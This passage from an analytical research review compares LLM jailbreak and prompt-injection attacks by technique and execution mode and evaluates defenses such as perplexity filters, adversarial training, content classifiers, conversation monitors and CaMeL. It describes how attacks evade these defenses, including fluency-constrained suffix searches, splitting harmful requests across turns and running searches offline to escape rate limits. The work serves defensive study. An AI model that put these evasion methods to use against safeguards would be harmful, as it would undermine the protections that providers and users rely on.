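Scripts and optimizers are easier to compare than people and programs, because researchers can use the same requests and the same computer for both. Nasr and colleagues ran the fixed injection template from the AgentDojo benchmark and their own search program on the same tasks. Without any added defense, the template succeeded 30% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and never on GPT-5 Mini. The search program succeeded 100% of the time on Gemini, with a median of 13 queries per success, and 75% of the time on GPT-5 Mini, with a median of 58.

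The template and the program had the same route and objective, but the template got one try and the program got up to 800. The program could also change its technique. The template presents its text as an important instruction, while some of the program's successful attacks presented the attacker's task as a required step in the user's own task. Part of the gain may therefore come from a better technique, which a script could now reuse.

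Comparing different kinds of optimizer is harder, because Nasr and colleagues chose whichever attack seemed most promising for each of their 12 defenses. They used the search program and human contestants on eight defenses and reinforcement learning on the other four. Only one defense, RPO, faced two kinds of optimizer. RPO uses gradient search to tune text that is added to the prompt to block harmful requests. Attacks using gradient search broke RPO in 96% of cases, and attacks using reinforcement learning did so in 98%. The two rates differ little, but both are so close to 100% that they leave little room for a difference.

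A closer comparison on recent models comes from Franco's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*. PAP and TAP both reword requests, but PAP does so once without seeing the target's reply, which makes it scripted, while TAP's search is optimized. Franco ran both on the same requests with the same panel of judges:

| Target | PAP | TAP | TAP's rate divided by PAP's |
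|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 3.00% | 8.52% | 2.8 |
| Fable 5 | 0.42% | 5.02% | 12.0 |
| Fable 5.1 | 7.63% | 8.75% | 1.1 |

Search made success 12 times as likely on one model but barely helped on its successor. The benefit of a mode therefore seems to depend heavily on the target, which a single estimate of "the effect of optimization" would not show.

Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1 than against the other two, which may have made the single rewrites more persuasive. A different model also scored the branches of TAP's search in that round and may have guided the search less well. Comparisons between rows are therefore less reliable than the comparison between PAP and TAP within each of the first two rows.

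Within a row, the attacks differ in more than mode. PAP always uses persuasion, while TAP can move to any rewording that scores well. TAP also sends several prompts for each one that PAP sends. Most successful adaptive attacks worked within one or two rounds of refinement, so a script that sent a few independent rewrites might achieve much of the same gain, though Franco didn't test this.

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) comes closer to holding the technique constant. It tests attacks on agents that operate a web browser, and every attack consists of a pop-up and the page it leads to. One attacker uses a default pop-up and page without knowing the defense. Another spends up to ten rounds refining them for each defense, using the agent's responses and sometimes the defense's explanations. A third reuses pages optimized against a different agent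 and makes no test queries.

The third condition is especially useful because it separates finding an attack from using it. If transferred pages work almost as well as refined ones, an attacker needs only a copy of a refined page and doesn't have to run the search. The design lacks a script that tries ten different pop-ups without feedback, so it can't distinguish between the benefit of learning from the replies and the benefit of having ten tries.

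### Attempts and expert hours

AI companies and government testers usually report how attack success changes with the number of attempts or the time spent, not how it differs between people, scripts, optimizers and agents. Anthropic has published prompt injection success rates by attempt count in its system cards, the documents that accompany its new models. For Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface, the success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6% without extra safeguards and, according to VentureBeat, 57.1% with them.

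Later models did much better on some tests. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that, on a Gray Swan benchmark, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. In a separate test of browser agents, no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. If the scenarios were a random sample, the true success rate for similar scenarios would be below about 2.3%, with 95% confidence.

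These numbers can't be combined into a single trend with the 63% that The Decoder reported for Opus 4.5 after 100 attempts, because the tests and the number of attempts differ. They also don't show the effect of mode, because fifteen stored injections and fifteen rounds of a search both count as 15 attempts, even though only the search can use earlier failures to adjust later attempts.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures a model's resistance by the time its experts need to jailbreak it. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in the effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of harmful request. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) describes an increase from 10 minutes to 7 hours, probably for the same pair. Davies leads the institute's red team, which had broken every system it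 tested. The time also depended on the subject, since jailbreaks took 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content.

These times seem to have stayed in the same range in 2026. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from the newest version of ChatGPT at the time.

Expert time is a useful measure of how persistent an attacker has to be, but it can include automated attacks as well as manual ones. The Star describes testers responding to a refusal by having a custom algorithm send thousands of prompts. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute introduced an automated method for finding universal jailbreaks, which work on many requests. In six hours, an expert might make a few hundred attempts by typing, or many thousands with such tools. Reports of expert hours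 would be easier to compare with other results if they also gave the number of queries and the cost of computing.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies changes the execution mode and keeps everything else the same:

| Comparison | Technique | Interaction shape | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mulla and colleagues: manual and automated | Free | Free | 8 and 472.5 attempts per session |
| Li and colleagues: people and automated attacks | Free | Several messages and one | 30 minutes per tester; default settings for programs |
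| Nasr and colleagues: contestants and search | Free | Same | Up to about 500 people; one run of 800 queries |
| Downey-Webb and colleagues: human-written and optimized prompts | Changes with the mode | Same | Finished prompts; searches of different sizes |
| Hagendorff and colleagues: plain requests and planned conversations | Changes with the mode | One message and ten turns | One request; up to four attackers |
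| Franco: PAP and TAP | Similar | Same | One prompt and a three-round search |
| *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*: fixed and refined pages | Nearly the same | Same | One default page and up to ten rounds |

A factorial experiment, which tests every combination of two or more factors, could separate the effects of technique and mode. It would test four techniques (role-play, persuasion, encoding and demonstration by example) in each of the four modes (people, scripts, optimizers and agents), for a total of 16 combinations. It would have to exclude unreadable suffixes because people can't write ones that work.

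Every attacker would get the same targets and requests and use the same route. Each attempt would be a single message to a target with no memory of earlier attempts, as in PAIR, but the attacker could remember them. In the scripted mode, a language model could write the prompts without seeing any replies. Each mode would need several people or attacking models, because Hagendorff and colleagues' four attackers differed so much.

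To check that attackers keep to the assigned technique, reviewers who don't know the mode could classify each prompt. A prompt that used another technique would still count against the budget but could not count as a success. This rule puts agentic attackers at a disadvantage, because choosing the technique is part of what makes them agentic. The experiment should therefore include a condition in which attackers in every mode may use any of the four techniques. Comparing it with the assigned conditions would show how much the freedom to choose affects success.

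Equal cost is difficult to define. A budget of $20 per request might pay for half an hour of a tester's time at $40 an hour. On the old model Vicuna, where PAIR needed less than three cents per success, the same $20 would pay for hundreds of successful searches. Programs therefore get far more queries than people for the same money, and holding both to the same number of queries would leave most of the programs' budget unspent. Spending is the more useful measure for predicting what real attackers can do, and the number of queries is more useful for finding out whether one mode makes better attempts. Researchers could record both for every attempt and plot success against each. They should list the cost of writing a script or training an attacker separately, since an attacker can spread it over many requests.

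The results could be analyzed with a standard model of the odds of success. If *p*<sub>*tm*</sub> is the success rate for technique *t* in mode *m*, then

log(*p*<sub>*tm*</sub> / (1 − *p*<sub>*tm*</sub>)) = μ + *a*<sub>*t*</sub> + *b*<sub>*m*</sub> + *c*<sub>*tm*</sub>.

Here μ is a baseline, *a*<sub>*t*</sub> is the effect of the technique, *b*<sub>*m*</sub> is the effect of the mode, and *c*<sub>*tm*</sub> is the interaction, the additional effect specific to that combination. Suppose a search raises the success rate of role-play from 20% to 40%, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Without an interaction, it would raise the success rate of encoding from 10% to about 23%. If encoding stayed at 10%, the benefit of searching would depend on the technique, and researchers couldn't give one figure for it.

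Such an experiment would be feasible. Telling a 5% success rate from a 10% one takes about 430 requests per mode, or about 108 for each technique within it, at the usual 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For one target, the manual part would take 215 hours at half an hour per request, which is less than the 240 hours Li and colleagues spent on a separate test with 43 biology questions. Detecting an interaction of five percentage points would take roughly four times as many requests, so a first experiment might be able to measure only the average effect of each mode.

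The easiest experiment to run needs no human attackers. Researchers could give an attacking model the same technique, requests and number of queries in two conditions, but show it the target's replies and scores in only one. Any reliable difference in success would then come from the feedback.

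## How mixed categories steer the choice of defenses

A defense can respond only to what it can detect, such as the wording of a message, the source of a document or the number of requests from an account. Labels such as "optimization-based" and "manual" describe how someone made an attack, which the system under attack usually can't see. A defense chosen to match such a label may work only because the attacks known at the time shared some visible feature. Researchers ran into this problem in 2023 and 2024, first with filters that flag improbable text and then with training against a single search program.

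### A filter for "optimized" attacks

Perplexity measures how improbable a text looks to a language model. For a text of *t* tokens,

PPL = exp(−(1/*t*) Σ log *p*(*x*<sub>*i*</sub> | *x*<sub>&lt;*i*</sub>)),

where *p*(*x*<sub>*i*</sub> | *x*<sub>&lt;*i*</sub>) is the probability the model gives to each token after reading the earlier ones. A perplexity of 40 means that predicting the next token was, on average, as hard as guessing among 40 equally likely options. Ordinary English scores low and GCG's strings of unrelated tokens score very high, so a filter can block any prompt above a threshold.

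Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, generated 1,407 prompts with GCG and measured their perplexity with GPT-2, a small, older model. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000. A threshold alone would have caused many false alarms, because code, mathematics and very short messages can have even higher perplexity. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a classifier on perplexity and length together, using about 175,000 ordinary prompts for comparison. In the final test, it caught 355 of 359 GCG attacks but none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks.

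Alon and Kamfonas described their filter as succeeding against machine-generated suffixes and failing against human-crafted jailbreaks. But the two groups also differed in readability. The data included no readable machine-generated attacks and no unreadable human-written ones, so it couldn't show whether the filter depended on authorship or readability.

In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) also defined their target by execution mode, as attacks crafted by optimizers, but they tested only one optimizer, GCG. They set their perplexity filter's threshold at the highest perplexity of any request in AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, so that only the added suffix could trigger the filter. Almost no GCG prompt got past it on any of five models. A version that scored ten tokens at a time also blocked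 about one in ten ordinary prompts, which they considered too many for a filter that rejects whatever it flags.

They then let the attacker optimize against the filter by adding perplexity to GCG's loss:

*L* = (1 − α) × *L*<sub>target</sub> + α × *L*<sub>ppl</sub>.

The first term rewards suffixes that make the model agree, and the second rewards probable text. With α at 0.1, the attacks almost always passed a filter that scored the whole prompt, but only 20% passed the ten-token version. With more weight on perplexity, the attack did worse than the plain request. Jain and colleagues concluded that even an attacker who knew everything about such a filter could find it difficult to evade, although they warned that better optimizers might change this.

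AutoDAN, whose search starts from a readable role-play prompt, appeared the next month. Liu and colleagues compared it with GCG and with the original hand-written prompt, and got these results on Llama 2 7B:

| Attack | Execution mode | Technique | Perplexity | Success without filter | Success with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written DAN prompt | Manual | Role-play | 23 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
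| AutoDAN | Optimized | Role-play | 54 | 60.8% | 60.8% |
| GCG | Optimized | Unreadable suffix | 1,028 | 45.4% | 0.0% |

The filter stopped GCG but not AutoDAN, although the two share a mode. It also failed to stop the hand-written prompt, which shares a technique with AutoDAN. On two other models, GCG still succeeded about 40% of the time with the filter in place, so this filter was less effective than the one Jain and colleagues built. AutoDAN's success rate didn't change on any of the three models.

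The difficulty that Jain and colleagues found was specific to GCG, which had to search for fluent text by swapping single tokens. AutoDAN avoided this difficulty by starting with fluent text and making only changes that kept it fluent.

### Where perplexity filters stand now

Perplexity filters still detect unreadable text well. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested one on prompt injections hidden in emails, which reach the model by a different route from the jailbreaks above. It reports that the filter worked extremely well against one automated attack, Beam Search, whose output people can't interpret, and poorly against another, Actor Critic, whose output they can.

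Even suffixes found by a program can look ordinary. *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) describes reusable suffixes that take little compute to find and whose perplexity overlaps with that of ordinary instructions, so filters tuned to GCG miss them. It suggests that a defender might do better by scoring only the added text, but doesn't test this. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), an attack called BEAST raised the average perplexity in only 9 of 21 examples and the maximum perplexity in only 2. Perplexity also varied so much among the examples that any threshold would have missed many attacks or blocked many harmless texts. The paper recommends perplexity filters only in combination with other defenses.

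Attack designers have adjusted too. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) notes that many methods now enforce fluency, and calls low perplexity a de facto constraint on attacks. Two results from 2026 fit this description. In *NeuronFuzz* (2026), a perplexity filter lowered the success rate of fluent, optimized templates by only 2 to 8 percentage points on four models. In *Diagnose Before You Refine* (2026), PAIR succeeded 57% of the time on Qwen2.5-7B with or without a perplexity filter.

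*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026), an audit of six defenses, tested a perplexity filter at five thresholds, using 100 public jailbreak prompts on six models. The filter flagged none of the 3,000 records. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the audit set out to test "semantic" jailbreaks and counts a jailbreak as semantic only if its perplexity is in the normal range.

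The audit's success rates should also be interpreted cautiously. On the model Phi-4, jailbreaks worked 24% of the time with no defense and 11% with the perplexity filter. Because the filter flagged nothing, something else must have caused the 13-point drop. Pratap and colleagues also report that the rate on Phi-4 rose from 24% to 38% with SmoothLLM, a defense that randomly alters characters in several copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote. They attribute the increase to the defense, but it is about as large as the unexplained drop.

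Their paper shows that the confusion over optimized attacks has lasted. It groups GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR as "token-level" attacks and describes their output as statistically unusual text, usually concentrated in a suffix. That description fits GCG, but AutoDAN's prompts had perplexities of about 39 to 54 in tests by Liu and colleagues, and PAIR's prompts are ordinary sentences. Anyone who relied on this grouping would expect a perplexity filter to stop all three.

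### Training against one optimizer

In adversarial training, developers attack a model, train it to refuse those attacks, and repeat. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) used this approach in *HarmBench* to build a model called R2D2, training it against only one attack, GCG.

A new GCG attack took them 20 minutes to produce, too slow to make one for every training step. They instead kept a pool of 180 attacks and reused them. At each step, the program drew eight attacks from the pool, improved them with five rounds of GCG against the current model, and then updated the model to reduce

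*L* = −log(1 − *p*(agreement | *x*)) − log *p*(refusal | *x*) + *L*<sub>chat</sub>.

The first term makes the model less likely to begin its response to attack *x* by agreeing, the second makes a fixed refusal more likely, and the third preserves its ability to hold ordinary conversations. Every 50 steps, the program reset a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied. The full 500 steps took 16 hours on eight graphics processors.

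Mazeika and colleagues compared R2D2 with Zephyr 7B, a similar model without this training. These are the success rates for 400 harmful requests:

| Attack | Technique | Execution mode | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | None | Scripted | About 66% | 14.2% |
| GCG | Unreadable suffix | Optimized | 69.5% | 5.5% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Mixed | Manual | 66.0% | 13.6% |
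| AutoDAN | Role-play | Optimized | 75.0% | 17.0% |
| PAP | Persuasion | Scripted | 32.9% | 24.3% |
| PAIR | Mostly rewording | Optimized | 58.8% | 48.0% |
| TAP | Mostly rewording | Optimized | 66.5% | 60.8% |

The four optimized attacks have success rates on R2D2 from 5.5% to 60.8%. Describing R2D2 as "robust to optimization-based attacks" would therefore be accurate for a buyer concerned about GCG but would badly mislead one concerned about TAP. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement was smaller for methods unlike GCG, such as PAIR and TAP.

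Much of the large drop for AutoDAN and the human-written jailbreaks probably came from teaching the model to refuse harmful requests in general, rather than from training against GCG also protecting against role-play. Zephyr answered about two thirds of harmful requests when asked directly, so it had learned little about refusing. R2D2 answered 14.2%, and its rates for AutoDAN and the human-written prompts are close to that, so these prompts added almost nothing to a plain request. TAP still raised the rate by about 47 points over a plain request.

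Technique alone doesn't explain the table either. PAP and TAP both reword requests, but TAP did far better on R2D2. Some of that difference could come from TAP's search. PAP was also weak to begin with, doing worse on Zephyr than the plain request.

Mazeika and colleagues suggest training on several diverse attacks, but which attacks count as diverse depends on how one classifies them. A team that took "diverse" to mean several optimizers might add PEZ, GBDA, UAT and AutoPrompt, four other programs that search for strings of tokens. R2D2 already held the success rates of all four to 5.5% or less without training on any of them. The team would use a lot of computing time and leave the model as vulnerable to PAIR and TAP as before.

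Later studies found the same pattern. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) reports that training against GCG worked extremely well against two other suffix attacks, AmpleGCG and Zhu's AutoDAN (not the method of the same name by Liu and colleagues). It held the success rate of BEAST, another suffix attack, to at most 50%. All of these attacks add a string to the request, so the results show that the training generalizes within one kind of text.

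*Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) trained three small models by R2D2's method, using an attack called SimpleAdaptive instead of GCG, and then tested them against more varied attacks. The average attack success rate fell from 58% to 10%, and the rates for attacks that resembled SimpleAdaptive, including AutoDAN, fell to nearly zero. PAIR still succeeded 21% of the time and PAP 19%. These two differ in mode, but both produce fluent, reworded requests. The multi-turn attack Crescendo succeeded almost as often as before the training.

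*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes adversarial training as still the basic defense against jailbreaks, but not enough on its own. Newer versions train models on attacks produced by both hand-made rules and optimizers, in the hope that this variety will help the models resist unseen attacks. However, Nasr and colleagues broke several models trained this way.

### What each control acts on

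One can sort defenses by the property of an attack that they respond to, using the same axes as for the attacks themselves:

| Control | Acts on | What it leaves uncovered | Evidence for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Technique, if it makes text improbable | Readable attacks by people or programs | Measured |
| Classifier on the input | Technique and harm category | Rewordings that hide the harm | Measured |
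| Classifier on the output | Objective, if it is forbidden content | Encoded answers; actions that look ordinary | Inferred |
| Conversation monitor | Interaction shape | Series of questions that each look harmless | Measured |
| Separation by origin, as in CaMeL | Route | Jailbreaks that the user types | Inferred from the design |
| Rate limits and account bans | Execution mode, at the time of use | Attacks finished elsewhere | Inferred from transfer tests |

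*Content classifiers* read text and judge whether it is harmful. In *Diagnose Before You Refine*, Llama Guard reduced PAIR's success rate from 57% to 32% when applied to the input and to 24% when applied to the output. Another output filter reduced it to 3%. Output filters have an advantage because an attacker can disguise the request by rewording it but still wants a recognizable answer. The researchers applied these filters only to the final prompts or responses, so the rates don't show how often PAIR would succeed if it searched with the filter in place.

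Mazeika and colleagues mention that a jailbroken model could help the attacker by encoding its answer, which an output filter might not recognize. A filter might also miss the forwarded emails in the web page example, since they may contain nothing harmful. Even when attacks rarely succeed against a filter, it can make the model worse for ordinary users, so the guardrail *SoK* measures how many harmless requests each filter blocks and how much delay and memory it adds.

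*Conversation monitors* look for attacks that build up over several messages. Pratap and colleagues tested one that gives each message a harm score, ℓ<sub>*i*</sub>, and keeps a running total:

*G*<sub>*i*</sub> = max(0, *G*<sub>*i*−1</sub> + ℓ<sub>*i*</sub>).

The monitor ends the conversation once the total *G* passes a threshold. This works if messages in an attack usually have positive scores and ordinary messages negative ones. Pratap and colleagues split each harmful request into four messages that could each pass as ordinary, so the total rarely rose. The monitor raised an alarm in only 12% of the conversations where the attack succeeded. Four of the six models had refused all 100 single-message attacks, yet the split requests succeeded on them in 5% to 76% of conversations. The published defense didn't specify a scoring rule, so the researchers chose their own, and another rule might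 do better.

*Separation by origin* restricts what an agent can do with an input based on where the input came from, regardless of its wording. The best-known example is CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes the agent's plan as a program in a restricted version of Python. CaMeL labels each input by its origin and checks every tool call against a policy before allowing it. In the web page example, CaMeL would label the outside address as coming from the page, and a policy could forbid sending the user's emails to any address with that label. An ordinary sandbox, which limits the tools an agent can use, would be weaker here because if it let the agent send email at all, the injected line could use that permission.

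Since the policy checks origin, it should treat a hidden line someone wrote in a minute the same as one GPT-Red refined over many trials. It should also have no effect on the role-play request, which comes from the user the system is supposed to obey. Both conclusions are inferences from the design, not test results. *Operationalizing CaMeL* notes that some features of Python make it hard to guarantee how information will flow, and recommends a simpler language built for security.

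Defenses based on an attack's delivery route can make an agent less useful. Willison quotes *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, a 2025 paper by Luca Beurer-Kellner and colleagues. Its patterns deliberately stop agents from solving arbitrary tasks, which the paper presents as a worthwhile trade. That may be true for a company whose agent does a few fixed jobs, but the trade is harder to accept for a general assistant.

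*Rate limits, account bans and monitoring for repeated attempts* respond to the number and pattern of requests, so they act on the execution mode. They should hinder Best-of-N, which needs many tries. Limiting it to 100 tries per request instead of 10,000 would have prevented nearly half of its successes on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Jain and colleagues similarly propose measuring attackers by how many times they can run a model. They value any defense that greatly raises the number of runs an attack needs, even if an attacker with more resources could still break it.

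A limit on requests can't affect a search that runs on the attacker's own computer. Liu and colleagues ran AutoDAN on Llama 2, which took about 12 minutes per prompt on one graphics processor, and then sent the finished prompts to GPT-3.5 Turbo. The prompts worked for 66% of requests. An attacker can also spread requests over several accounts. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) studies defenses that remember earlier requests, against attackers whose accounts the provider can't connect.

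### When a mixed category is good enough

A defender who has only the payload can't tell how someone produced it. AutoDAN's prompts, for example, read like the hand-written ones they came from, so a log entry containing one doesn't show whether a genetic search produced it. Recording execution mode separately may therefore seem like extra work for no benefit to someone choosing a text filter. They need a category that predicts whether the filter will work, and a mixed category can do that.

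In 2023, "machine-generated" was such a category. A prediction that Alon and Kamfonas's classifier would catch every machine-generated attack and miss every human-written one would have been right for 378 of the 382 attacks in the test, or 99%. A more precise label, such as "unreadable suffix", would have led to exactly the same predictions.

The two labels give different predictions once optimizers write readable text. Suppose the classifier catches 99% of unreadable attacks and no readable ones. If half of all machine-generated attacks are readable, it will catch only about half of them, while "unreadable suffix" would still predict the result correctly. A mixed category can therefore be adequate for a fixed set of attacks, such as last month's logs, and become unreliable when the attacks change, even if the classifier stays the same.

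The label can also lead defenders to overlook uses for a defense. Alon and Kamfonas suggested trying their perplexity filter on ciphers and Base64, to which language models also assign low probability. A person or a simple script can produce such text, so a defender who classifies perplexity filters as a defense against "optimized attacks" might never test them on it.

The people who built these defenses mostly understood their limits. Alon and Kamfonas wrote that perplexity wouldn't help against machine-generated attacks that are as fluent as human text. The guardrail *SoK* sorts attacks into a mixed list, but correctly says that perplexity filters work only against GCG-type attacks with unreadable suffixes. A mixed list doesn't mislead a reader who also looks at how each defense works.

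The evidence that labels have led to wrong decisions is weaker than the evidence that they are bad at predicting which defenses will work. Experiments show that perplexity filters miss readable optimized attacks and that training against GCG leaves PAIR and TAP largely effective. The grouping in *Breaking the Assumptions* shows that researchers still attribute GCG's visible features to other automated attacks. But none of these papers describes a company that installed the wrong defense because of a category's name, so the claim that this happens is an inference. A company that tested its filter on AutoDAN or PAIR before relying on it would have found the problem regardless of how it classified those attacks.

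## Does the separation improve threat models?

Companies usually write a threat model before they test anything, so a misleading category can do more damage there than in a study that runs every attack anyway. The case for giving technique and execution mode separate entries in a threat model depends on five claims:

1. A threat model must state both what can go wrong and what the attacker can spend.
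2. An attack's technique informs the part about what can go wrong, and its execution mode informs the part about spending.
3. Technique and mode vary separately enough to need an entry each.
4. Analysts can assign both reliably.
5. Separate entries change what a company decides to do.

### Harm and spending

Most security researchers would agree that a threat model needs to cover both harm and spending. *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026) defines risk as the likelihood of a harmful outcome combined with its severity. Cheaper attacks make harm more likely because more people can afford them.

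*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) separates harm from ease of attack in its analysis of a system that gives clinical recommendations. It draws a tree for each goal an attacker might have, with branches for the different ways of reaching that goal. When the goal is to change a recommendation, the impact score is 3.60 whether the attacker uses prompt injection, tampers with the model or intercepts web traffic, but the branches differ in how easy they are to exploit.

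Knowing an attack's technique is less useful for estimating harm than the argument assumes. Suppose an attacker plants the same instruction in an email that two assistants read. If the first can only read email, the worst result may be a false summary. If the second can also send email, it may leak the user's correspondence. The harm depends on the attacker's objective and the assistant's permissions. Technique is more useful for predicting which defenses could detect the attack.

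Execution mode is also only a rough guide to how much an attack costs to run. PAIR and GCG are both optimized attacks, for example, but PAIR is far cheaper.

### Measuring the attacker's cost directly

A threat model can also ignore labels and start from what the attacker can do and how much computation they can use. Valentyn Boreiko, Alexander Panfilov and colleagues took this approach in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, proposing a single threat model for attacks that earlier papers had tested under different rules. The attacker sends one message, can't change the system prompt and has to write reasonably ordinary text. The researchers measure computation as the number of arithmetic operations needed to produce the attack.

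To decide what counts as ordinary, they counted how often each token follows another in a trillion tokens of text. The probability of token *w* after token *v* is then

*P*(*w* | *v*) = *C*(*v*, *w*) / *C*(*v*),

where *C* is the number of times the token or pair appears. They add one to each pair's count so that unseen pairs don't get a probability of zero. From these probabilities they calculate the perplexity of every stretch of eight tokens, and they set the limit so that 99.9% of ordinary text passes. They also adapted each attack to the limit. GCG, for example, could choose only replacement tokens that passed the check.

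These are the average success rates for 300 harmful requests on ten open models:

| Attack | What it produces | No text limit | Adapted to the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRS, a random search | Suffix inside a fixed template | 89% | 82% |
| GCG | Suffix | 28% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | Role-play | 22% | 19% |
| PAIR | Reworded request | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | Suffix | 10% | 10% |

All five attacks are optimized, yet their success rates under the limit range from 10% to 82%. A threat model that lists only "an optimized attacker" would give almost no indication of how likely an attack is to succeed. Naming the technique wouldn't be enough either, because PRS, GCG and BEAST all add a suffix, yet PRS succeeds more often. PRS also wraps the request in a template, which may explain part of its lead. The attacks didn't use exactly equal resources, since each had its own stopping rule.

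The results also show why a threat model should assume that attackers adapt. The limit stopped nearly all of the original GCG and PRS attacks, but the success rates of the adapted versions fell by only a few percentage points.

Boreiko and colleagues compared their filter with one that uses the target model's own perplexity, testing PRS on Llama 2 7B with 50 requests. PRS succeeded 62% of the time against either filter, down from 90% without one. The median attack took about 5 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations against their filter and 2.3 × 10<sup>17</sup> against the self-perplexity filter. They argue that the self-perplexity filter gives a false sense of security, because a tester with limited computing power might mistake the extra computation needed for real resistance. Jain and colleagues, by contrast, value defenses that make attacks require more computation.

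Which view is more useful depends on the attacker's budget. A modern data-center processor might sustain 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second. At that rate, an attack would take about two minutes against one filter and ten against the other, a difference that would matter little to an attacker who can rent such a processor.

Counting operations has limits too. It misses the time a person takes to type four messages into a chatbot, which may fill an evening but uses almost no computing power. It also doesn't show whether the attacker did the calculations privately or by querying a provider that could have noticed. Execution mode helps estimate the resources an attack uses in a weaker sense, by indicating which ones to count: a person's hours, the number of messages a script sends, or the queries and computing power a search needs.

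### One leaf for every prompt

Technique and mode are logically independent, which is enough in principle to justify separate entries, even though some combinations are much more common than others. However, Maple and colleagues chose a single hierarchy after considering several independent dimensions.

A benchmark designed for MLCommons, an industry group that publishes shared tests for AI systems, was meant to give auditors results they could check and compare across releases. An earlier version grouped attacks under informal labels. If a prompt fits two categories, the success rate for each category depends on who sorted the prompts. If the mix of attacks changes between releases, a model may appear safer without having improved.

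They set six requirements for the taxonomy, some of which suit a threat model better than others:

| Requirement | Reason | Does a threat model need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Include only single-message prompt attacks | Testers can attribute failures to the prompt | No: attacks also arrive through documents and tools |
| Sort first by how the prompt works | Results point to the type of defense that failed | Partly: harm and access matter too |
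| Put each prompt in exactly one leaf | Different people get the same statistics | No: attackers can combine techniques |
| Use one splitting rule at each branch | New attacks have a clear place | Yes |
| Give every category prompts that testers can run | Others can check the results | Yes, if the company plans to test |
| Cover the major families of attack | A model can't score well by resisting only famous jailbreaks | Yes |

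The hierarchy has four main families. Perturbation changes the wording of a request, and Encoding Abuse hides the request in a code or format. Overt Carriers openly tell the model to drop its rules, for instance by giving it a persona, and Composition & Ordering depends on how the parts of a prompt fit together. New kinds of attack get new leaves, so prompts already classified can stay where they are.

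Maple and colleagues leave out prompts that combine techniques when no single one dominates. This makes sense for a benchmark, because ten techniques that can each be present or absent give 1,024 combinations, far too many to sample evenly, and a failure on a mixed prompt doesn't show which technique worked. But as Lu reports, real prompts often mix techniques. Although benchmark designers can disclose this gap and fill it later, a threat model with the same gap would leave out attacks that the company should expect.

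The MLCommons design is closer to a set of separate axes than its single hierarchy suggests. Maple and colleagues classify harm in another taxonomy, which they describe as orthogonal to this one. They also hold most of delivery constant. Every attack is a single message from an ordinary user with no access to the model's internals, so they don't need to classify route or interaction shape.

Maple and colleagues didn't hold execution mode constant, and it reappears lower in their hierarchy. The Perturbation family separates "plain" changes, which a person makes by hand, from "transfer" changes, which come from automated rewriting or long campaigns of trial and error. Both groups include paraphrases. A person and a program could write the same paraphrase, so an annotator who saw only the text couldn't tell which leaf it belonged in. This conflicts with the hierarchy's own rule that placement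 should depend only on what an observer can see in the prompt.

A separate field for who or what wrote the text would solve this problem. The hierarchy would then describe only technique, and each prompt would still belong to exactly one leaf. The need for reproducible labels is a good reason to avoid overlapping categories, but it doesn't require putting technique and mode in the same hierarchy.

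### Can analysts assign the labels?

Iyer and colleagues found fairly good agreement on technique, but they didn't test execution mode, which an analyst often has to guess.

Severity scores provide some indirect evidence, because they have long recorded how an attacker gets in separately from the damage. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates software flaws from 0 to 10. For flaws whose effects stay within one system, the score adds an impact part to an exploitability part, which is

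8.22 × *AV* × *AC* × *PR* × *UI*.

*AV* is the attack vector, or where the attacker can attack from, such as over a network or only with physical access. *AC* is the attack's complexity, *PR* the privileges the attacker needs, and *UI* whether another user has to do something first. Conditions that make an attack easier get higher numbers. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) uses a decision tree instead of a number to recommend how urgently to fix a flaw. One of its questions is whether attackers can automate the attack.

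In *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024) applied these and two other systems to 56 attacks on language models, eight of each of seven types, from jailbreaks to poisoned training data. Three language models scored every attack, and the researchers checked the models' reasoning and averaged the scores.

The scores barely distinguished the attacks. The attack vector was "network" for 55 of the 56. For 53, the evidence of exploitation was a proof of concept, meaning someone had shown the attack could work. By a count of the published ratings, 47 were automatable, and SSVC recommended an immediate response to 47. These ratings would give little help to a security team that had time to fix five problems and had to choose which ones. Mansour Bahar and Wazan conclude that existing systems are inadequate for attacks on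 language models.

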